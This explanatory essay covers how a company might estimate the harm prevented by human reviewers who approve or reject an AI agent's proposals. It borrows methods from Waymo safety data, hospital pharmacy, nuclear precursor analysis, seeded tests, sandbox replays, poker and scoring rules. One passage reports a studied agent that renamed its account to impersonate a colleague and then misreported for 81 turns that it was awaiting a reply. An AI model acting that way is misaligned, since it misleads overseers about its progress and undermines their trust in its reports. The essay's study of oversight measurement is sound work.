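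Ten years later, there is enough driving data to answer some of these questions. Over the 271 million miles up to June 2026, Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95% fewer with serious or fatal injuries. That means roughly 180 injury crashes instead of about 1,020, and about three crashes with serious or fatal injuries instead of 58. Differences this large are very unlikely to be due to chance.

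These are the company's own figures, but researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, found a similar pattern. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles with 222 billion miles driven by humans. It counted 64 Waymo crashes serious enough that a reasonable person would have reported them to the police. Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68% lower than that of human drivers, with an uncertainty range of 60% to 75%.

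The same study's results are much less certain for individual types of crash. Three of the 64 crashes involved cyclists. That is 1.19 times the human rate, but the margin of error runs from 0.38 to 3.69 times, so the cars could be much safer for cyclists or much more dangerous. None of the 64 was fatal. Human drivers would average about 1.1 fatal crashes over 50 million miles, so a fleet exactly as dangerous would have none about a third of the time.

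Waymo (2026) reported that its cars had no serious or fatal crashes in 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, while human drivers would have had about 1.2 over the same distance. A fleet only as safe as human drivers would have a 30% chance of having none. Waymo's cars also had about one crash in which an airbag went off, compared with about 16 for human drivers. A fleet only as safe as human drivers would have less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of doing that well.

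Deaths remain the hardest outcome to measure. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reported in September 2026 that Waymo still did not report fatal crashes separately because its cars had driven too few miles for a statistically significant result. The fleet has now driven almost 275 million miles, but that distance would be enough only if there had been no deaths. In September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of an empty Waymo car, and another vehicle then struck and killed the rider, according to Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe Arizona* (2025). Nothing in that account suggests that the Waymo car was at fault, but the company's comparisons count crashes regardless of fault.

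If the human rate in Teoh and colleagues' data held for all 271 million miles, human drivers would have had about six fatal crashes. Waymo would then need to have had no more than one for the improvement to be statistically significant. A fleet with half the human risk would have that few about 20% of the time.

More miles of data do not show which comparison is right. Teoh and colleagues point out that the human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so it reflects how people drive rather than how well they could. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that other critics say comparing new cars full of sensors with all the old cars on the road mostly shows that automatic emergency braking works.

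Scale and a comparison group made the progress since 2016 possible. Waymo's cars now drive over 4 million miles a week, or 275 million in about 16 months. Millions of people kept driving themselves on the same streets, and police records of their crashes provided the comparison. A company whose only reviewer checks every risky proposal has much less data about what happens with review, and none about what happens without it.

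## How can averted harm be estimated when nothing happened?

Hospitals and nuclear regulators also need to know how much harm their precautions prevent. They can't wait for enough disasters to count, so they estimate how likely the harm was and how bad it would have been. A company that reviews AI proposals can use their methods, and it can also run some tests that hospitals and regulators can't.

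### What hospital pharmacists prevent

When a hospital pharmacist notices a wrong dose, she suggests a change to the doctor. If the doctor agrees, nobody finds out whether the original dose would have harmed the patient. Many hospitals value such interventions with a method that Nesbit and colleagues published in 2001:

harm averted = probability of an adverse drug event without the intervention × cost of an event

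An adverse drug event is roughly any harm to a patient connected with a medicine. A rater sets the probability of such an event at 0, 0.01, 0.1, 0.4 or 0.6. For example, failing to reduce the dose of a diabetes drug for a patient with weak kidneys is rated 0.4.

Gallagher, Byrne and colleagues (2014), in *Cost-outcome description of clinical pharmacist interventions in a university teaching hospital*, applied the method to a year of interventions in Cork, Ireland.

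| Judged probability of harm | Interventions | Expected events averted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 119 | 71.4 |
| 0.4 | 1,101 | 440.4 |
| 0.1 | 1,514 | 151.4 |
| 0.01 | 683 | 6.8 |
| 0 | 840 | 0 |
| Total | 4,257 | 670.0 |

The 670 events come to €708,221 at €1,057 each, compared with €81,942 for the pharmacists' time. Nobody observed any of these events. About two-thirds of them come from the 0.4 category, so if the true probability there were 0.2, the total would fall to about €475,000.

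One researcher assigned the scores, mostly without seeing the patients' notes. Two other pharmacists rated a sample of 100 interventions and largely agreed with him, but their shared opinion about the risks could still be wrong. In other studies, the raters were not the people who made the interventions. Kopp, Mrsan and colleagues (2007), in *Cost implications of and potential adverse events prevented by interventions of a critical care pharmacist*, had two pharmacists independently judge a third pharmacist's interventions. *The Role of the Clinical Pharmacist in an Irish University Teaching Hospital* used the median score of five raters, including a general practitioner.

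The assumed cost of each event matters even more than the probabilities. Gallagher and colleagues used a figure of €1,057 from German hospitals for every event, mild or severe. Using an older American estimate instead raises the benefits from 8.6 to 49 times the costs. They also counted every suggestion, although doctors had accepted 1,275 and rejected 61, and it is unknown whether they accepted the other 2,921. Counting only the known acceptances reduces the benefits to 2.6 times the costs. *A cost–benefit analysis of hospital-wide medication reviews* avoids this problem by including only accepted suggestions.

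*Methods used to attribute costs avoided from pharmacist interventions in acute care* (Narayan, Abraham and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 39 studies. Only 18 mentioned a probability of harm, and only one of those combined it with the cost of the specific harm. The other 21 in effect assumed that harm was certain. In Cork, that assumption would have raised the estimate to €3.6 million for the 3,417 interventions with a probability above zero.

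A company could use the same method for rejections by having people other than the reviewer rate what each proposal might have done. But it would have to change the scale. The lowest score is zero, so a suggestion that makes a patient's treatment worse counts as harmless. With that scale, the company would never charge a reviewer for the $2,000 she gives up by rejecting a good proposal, so she could only gain by rejecting more.

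### Near misses at nuclear plants and in the air

Since 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has calculated how close events at nuclear plants came to damaging a reactor core. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* page, plants report equipment failures and other events, and staff screen the reports. For serious events, staff use a computer model of the plant to calculate the probability of core damage, given what went wrong. If equipment was broken but was not needed during that time, they calculate how much the risk rose while it was out of order.

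A much simplified example shows the idea. Suppose a plant loses its outside power. The core will be damaged only if two emergency generators both fail, each with a probability of 1 in 100, and the crew then fails to restore power in time, with a probability of 1 in 10. The probability of core damage is

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.00001

or 1 in 100,000. If one generator was already broken when the power went out, the probability is 1 in 1,000. The NRC generally calls an event a *precursor* if the figure is at least 1 in a million, though it sets a higher bar for some events. It reports events of at least 1 in 1,000 to Congress.

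In 2024, plants submitted 165 reports, and the NRC found ten precursors, one of them through an inspection rather than a report. Hunter (2025), in *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, lists a reactor in Texas that lost outside power that July and shut down automatically, with a core damage probability of about 4 in a million. Hunter also shows why adding up the probabilities is better than counting the events. Two of the 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024 account for about 65% of the total risk.

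The NRC's figure is neither an expected difference formed beforehand nor a realized difference. It takes the failures that happened as given and averages over what might have happened next. Consider again the bank whose fraud check stops 90% of harmful transfers. If investigators find that a transfer the reviewer rejected really was harmful, the NRC's approach values the rejection at 0.1 × $1,000,000 = $100,000, even if the check would in fact have stopped that transfer. If the transfer was harmless, the rejection scores −$2,000. One transfer in 100 is harmful, so the average is

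0.01 × 100,000 − 0.99 × 2,000 = −$980

the same as the expected difference. The method therefore removes luck in whether the backup works, but not luck in which transfers are harmful.

These calculations are only as accurate as the model's assumptions. The example assumes that the two generators fail independently. If they share a faulty part, so that one failure raises the chance of the other from 1% to 10%, the risk is ten times as high. A reviewer and an automated backup could also share a weakness, such as relying on the same misleading log.

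European aviation authorities classify near misses more roughly. Under the European Risk Classification Scheme, which the European Commission adopted in 2020, safety staff judge how bad an accident could plausibly have been and how close the event came to one. To judge closeness, they consider which safeguards failed and which remained. If two airliners are on converging courses, the possible accident is equally severe whether a controller notices minutes ahead or the pilots swerve at the last moment, but the last-moment escape gets a worse rating. The scheme helps authorities decide which events deserve attention, but its ratings are categories rather than amounts, so a company couldn't subtract the value of forgone gains from them.

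### Planting harmful proposals

A company can measure how well its reviewers spot danger by planting harmful proposals, called *seeded tests*, among the real ones. Airports already do something similar with software that adds pictures of fictional threats to X-ray scans of luggage at unpredictable moments, then shows the screener whether she caught them. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), presents this as a way to keep people attentive when real errors are rare.

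Engineers would write harmful proposals that resemble the AI system's own, disable them so that approval does nothing, and record how many the reviewer rejects. They should plant harmless proposals too, to find out how often she rejects those. The expected difference she makes over N proposals is then

N × [h × d × S − (1 − h) × f × G]

where h is the share of real proposals that are harmful, d the share of harmful ones she rejects, S the loss from each, f the share of harmless ones she rejects, and G the gain from each.

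Suppose she rejects 45 of 50 harmful tests and 10 of 200 harmless ones, so that d is 90% and f is 5%. If 1% of real proposals would lose $1,000,000 and the others would earn $2,000, her expected difference over 1,000 proposals is

10 × 0.9 × 1,000,000 − 990 × 0.05 × 2,000 = $8,901,000.

A backup that stops 90% of the losses would reduce this to $801,000.

Fifty tests give a 95% confidence interval of about 79% to 96% for her detection rate, and she could complete them in a few weeks. Measuring her effect from actual losses can take decades. But the tests don't measure h or S, which have to be estimated from past incidents or expert judgement. If only 1 in 1,000 real proposals is harmful, the $8.9 million falls to about $800,000.

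The planted proposals must also resemble the real dangers. Suppose 80% of harmful proposals are crude and 20% are subtle, and she catches 98% of the crude ones but only 40% of the subtle ones. If engineers plant only crude ones, she appears to stop 98% of the harm. If each subtle one would cause ten times as much damage, she really stops

(0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 10 × 0.4) / (0.8 + 0.2 × 10) = 57%.

Tests can also change the overseer's behaviour. Planting one harmful proposal for every real one doubles the number of harmful proposals she sees, which may make her more alert. That is a benefit if the tests continue, but the rate at which she catches them in a one-week trial would overstate how well she performs afterwards.

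Anthropic ran a seeded test with a fake permission prompt, which 13.6% of testers rejected. Each tester saw only one fake, so the result is a rate for the group as a whole. It can't show whether every tester would catch about one danger in seven or whether a seventh of them would catch every danger.

### What a rejection rate leaves out

People usually go along with automated systems, according to recent figures. Anthropic's users approved 97% of permission prompts. An audit cited by the EDPS found that Spanish police followed the recommendations of VioGén, a system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. The EDPS notes that this may reflect trust in the tool, but also raises doubts about whether officers were exercising independent judgement.

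Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe "approval fatigue", in which people who keep approving an AI agent's prompts stop paying attention to them. (An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks in many steps, using tools such as a web browser.) Fatigue can produce a high approval rate, but so can an agent that rarely proposes anything bad. The rejection rate r mixes three quantities:

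r = h × d + (1 − h) × f

The table shows three ways a reviewer could reject 30 of 1,000 proposals. Each harmful proposal would lose $1,000,000 and each harmless one would earn $2,000.

| Reviewer | Harmful proposals received | Harmful ones rejected | Harmless ones rejected | Expected difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive | 10 | 9 | 21 | +$8,958,000 |
| Rejects 3% at random | 10 | 0.3 on average | 29.7 on average | +$240,600 |
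| Reviews a safe system | 0 | 0 | 30 | −$60,000 |

The rate doesn't determine the realized difference either. There is a 74% chance that none of the random reviewer's 30 rejections is of a harmful proposal, in which case the rejections cost the company $60,000. If exactly one is, they save the company $942,000.

Seeded tests make the rejection rate more useful. Once the company knows d and f, it can rearrange the formula to estimate how many real proposals are harmful:

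h = (r − f) / (d − f)

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. For the attentive reviewer, r is 3%, d is 90% and f is about 2.1%, so h is about 1%. This estimate is very sensitive to f. If f is actually 2.6%, h is less than half as large. Measuring f to within a standard error of 0.1 percentage points would take about 20,000 harmless tests, so few companies will be able to estimate a small hazard rate this way.

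Counting rejections also misses the control people exercise earlier. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at one company. The developers restricted agents before giving them a task, planned the work with them, watched them, and checked the results. A developer who blocks an agent from deleting files in advance may prevent more harm than one who rejects deletions one by one, but will have fewer rejections on record.

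### Carrying out rejected proposals safely

Engineers can estimate the harm a particular rejected proposal would have caused by replaying it in a *sandbox*, a copy of the company's systems. They save the state of the systems when the reviewer decides. Later, they carry out the proposal in the copy, with stand-ins for anything outside the company, such as its bank, and put a value on the result. If chance could affect the result, they repeat the run and average the values.

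It isn't obvious how long a replay should run. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied 95 failed runs by groups of AI agents. In the typical run, the error occurred 18% of the way through, and the gap between the error and the visible failure was about two-thirds of the run's length. An AI model annotated the runs, and it rated its own confidence as high in only 38 of the 95 records. A replay that ended soon after the rejected step would therefore miss many failures.

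Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. If a reviewer had rejected the renaming, replaying that step alone to estimate the averted harm would show only a badly named account. A longer replay would show that the whole task failed.

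The agent may also behave differently in the replay because, as Wang and colleagues point out, its model writes each request afresh. Engineers can replay the exact action that the reviewer rejected, but they usually have to let the agent generate what comes next. Each run therefore shows only one way things could have continued, which is another reason to repeat it.

Simulations of the outside world are probably the weakest part of such an estimate. Zhu and Cai (2026) observe in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* that researchers often evaluate safeguards only in settings they can reset. A simulated bank can show that a payment would have left the account, but not whether the real recipient would have returned the money.

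Suppose a reviewer rejects 1,000 standard proposals, of which ten would have lost the million, but the sandbox reveals only six of those losses. The replays credit her with

6 × 1,000,000 − 994 × 2,000 = $4,012,000

when she really saved $8,020,000. Engineers can look for such errors by replaying approved proposals and comparing the results with what happened. Most approved proposals are harmless, though, so they should also replay past incidents to see whether the sandbox reproduces the damage.

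A company could avoid imitation by letting a random sample of rejected proposals go ahead. Because the sample is random, the results would fairly represent the reviewer's rejections. But releasing 620 standard proposals, the number needed for a clear result, would cost almost $5 million on average. It would also be wrong to expose patients or customers to an already recognised danger just to measure the reviewer's performance. Random release is acceptable only if the worst possible result is small and reversible, and falls on people who have agreed to the risk.

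### From small harms to large ones

Small errors are often common enough for a company to measure how much a reviewer reduces them. If she halves them, the company could assume that she halves severe losses too. Safety managers have long reasoned this way. In 1931 H. W. Heinrich, who worked for an American insurer, claimed that for every major injury there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents with no injury.

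The assumption fails if small and large harms have different causes. A reviewer of payments may catch mistyped amounts, which cause most of the small errors, but miss a fraudulent supplier. Checking whether medium-sized errors also fell gives some protection against this mistake. If small errors fell by half but those above $50,000 did not fall, it would be unwise to assume that million-dollar losses had halved.

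Estimating how often severe losses occur requires a further assumption, about how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger. Suppose, as before, that every loss is at least $10,000 and the chance that it exceeds x is (10,000/x)^a. A company that doesn't know the exponent a can estimate it from n recorded losses:

a = n / (sum of ln(loss / 10,000))

The standard error is about a/√n. If 100 losses give an estimate of 1.2 for a, the standard error is 0.12, and a 95% range runs from about 0.96 to 1.44. The chance that a loss exceeds $1,000,000 is then between 1 in 85 and 1 in 740. At the top of the range for a, the average loss is about $33,000. At the bottom, the formula gives an infinite average, which no real company can have, so the average depends on the maximum loss one assumes.

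This uncertainty remains even if the formula is exactly right. We can't tell from a hundred moderate losses whether the formula still holds for far larger ones.

### Taking the luck out of poker

Poker researchers reduce the effect of luck on results without discarding the results. In *AIVAT* (2018), Burch, Schmid and colleagues present a method for judging players from fewer hands. It starts with a rough formula for what any position is worth to the player. Whenever the dealer turns a card, the method compares the position's value after that card with its average value over all the cards that could have come. If the position is worth $30 after the actual card and $10 on average, the player has had $20 of good luck, which the method subtracts from her winnings.

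These adjustments average out to zero because the odds of each card are known exactly, so a bad formula removes less of the luck but doesn't favour any player. The method can adjust similarly for the choices of a player whose strategy is known, such as a computer program. Burch and colleagues report that the method reduces the number of hands needed in a popular form of poker by a factor of more than ten.

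The same subtraction works for a reviewer's rejections if the company can replay them and knows the odds. Suppose a rough formula values rejecting a harmful standard proposal at $800,000 and rejecting a harmless one at nothing. If the chance of harm is 0.01, the average value is 0.01 × $800,000 = $8,000.

| What the replay shows | Realized difference | Estimated luck | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
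| Harm (1 in 100) | +$1,000,000 | 800,000 − 8,000 = +$792,000 | +$208,000 |
| No harm (99 in 100) | −$2,000 | 0 − 8,000 = −$8,000 | +$6,000 |

The adjusted scores still average 0.01 × 208,000 + 0.99 × 6,000 = $8,020, but their standard deviation is about $20,100 instead of $99,700, so the company would need about 25 rejections instead of 620 to see that the average is above zero. With a perfect formula, every adjusted score would equal the expected difference of $8,020.

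Unlike a poker player, though, the company doesn't know the exact odds. If the true chance of harm is 1 in 1,000, rejecting these proposals loses $998 on average. But if the company still assumes 1 in 100, the estimated luck averages −$7,200 instead of zero, and the adjusted scores average +$6,202. The adjustment would make a bad policy look good, and more data would make the company more confident in the wrong answer.

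To adjust for all the luck, the company would have to know every chance event between the decision and the result, the odds of each, and how each turned out. This is rarely possible for events like a supplier's bankruptcy or a hacker's choice of target, but it is possible when the company controls the randomness itself. Suppose it assigns proposals to reviewers at random from a pool that is half risky and half safe, and a typical reviewer averts $7,218 per risky proposal and nothing on safe ones. A reviewer who receives 60 risky proposals out of 100 has ten more than average, so the company can subtract 10 × $7,218 = $72,180 from her score without favouring anybody in the long run.

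The AI system may also provide known odds, since many models choose their words partly at random. Engineers could put the system in the same situation 1,000 times and count how often it proposes something harmful. This would show whether the proposal a reviewer saw was unusually bad, but not what it would have led to.

### Checking the estimates

Most of these methods depend on someone's probability estimates, which the company can test against events that do happen. An estimator is *calibrated* if events she gives a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. To check the Cork scores, for instance, researchers could find similar prescribing errors that no pharmacist caught and see whether about 40% of those in the 0.4 category harmed the patient.

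Calibration is easy to check for common events. If an estimator gives 200 proposals a 30% chance of causing a customer complaint, about 60 should cause one, and 100 complaints would show that her estimates were too low. Rare events are harder to check, because even if ten of 1,000 approved proposals with an estimated risk of 1% end in a loss, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.8%. A company can favour estimators who do well on common events, but predicting complaints may take different knowledge from predicting disasters.

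An estimator can also be calibrated without being very useful. In the earlier example of a log with some false warnings, one standard proposal in ten carries a warning. Those proposals have a 10% chance of the loss, and the others have none. An estimator who gives every proposal a 1% chance is calibrated. One who reads the log and gives 10% to proposals with a warning and 0% to the rest is also calibrated, and her estimates are far more helpful.

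A *proper scoring rule* rewards the more informative estimates. It gives each estimate a penalty once the result is known, and honest estimates have the lowest penalty on average. The quadratic rule is proper because, if the true chance is p and the estimate is q, the average penalty is

p × (1 − q)² + (1 − p) × q² = (q − p)² + p × (1 − p)

which is smallest when q equals p. Here the person who says 1% every time averages 0.0099, and the one who reads the log averages 0.0090.

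The logarithmic rule, which is also proper, sets the penalty at −ln(the probability given to what happened). Under this rule, the two estimators' average penalties are about 0.056 and 0.033, and telling them apart at two standard errors takes about 390 proposals, compared with about 1,470 under the quadratic rule. The logarithmic rule also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who puts the chance of a loss at zero and turns out to be wrong, so a careful estimator would say perhaps 0.01% instead.

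A scoring rule works only if the company scores every estimate, or chooses which ones to score without looking at the results. But people tend to examine risk estimates after something has gone wrong. Judging forecasts only when extreme events occur can discredit skilful forecasters, a problem that Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues call the *Forecaster's Dilemma* in a 2017 paper of that name. They demonstrate it using theory, simulations and forecasts of American inflation and growth.

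A sound estimator gives each standard proposal a 1% chance of the loss, while Vera gives every proposal 5%. Over all proposals, Vera's average quadratic penalty is worse, at 0.0115 against 0.0099. But if the company looks only at proposals that ended in a loss, Vera's penalty is 0.90 and the sound estimator's is 0.98, so Vera appears better, and someone who always gave a 100% chance of loss would appear perfect.

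Accident investigators are similarly tempted to rely on hindsight. Corcoran (2004) notes in *Defining and Analyzing Precursors* that people are very good at identifying the warning signs of famous disasters after the fact. To learn how well a warning sign predicts disaster, one also has to count the times it appeared and no disaster followed.

A company that cares mostly about large losses can still focus on them. It could score every estimate for proposals that might lose more than $500,000, because it knows the possible loss before the result. Lerch and colleagues also discuss weighted scoring rules, which put more emphasis on extreme outcomes without rewarding exaggeration.

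Estimates for rejected proposals need separate checks. An estimator may be accurate about the proposals that reviewers approve and still overestimate the danger of those they reject, which tend to be the unusual ones. Engineers can test this by asking her for a probability before they replay a rejected proposal in a sandbox, then comparing her estimate with the result. If her estimates and the results repeatedly differ, the engineers would have to find out whether she is imagining dangers or the sandbox is failing to reproduce real ones.
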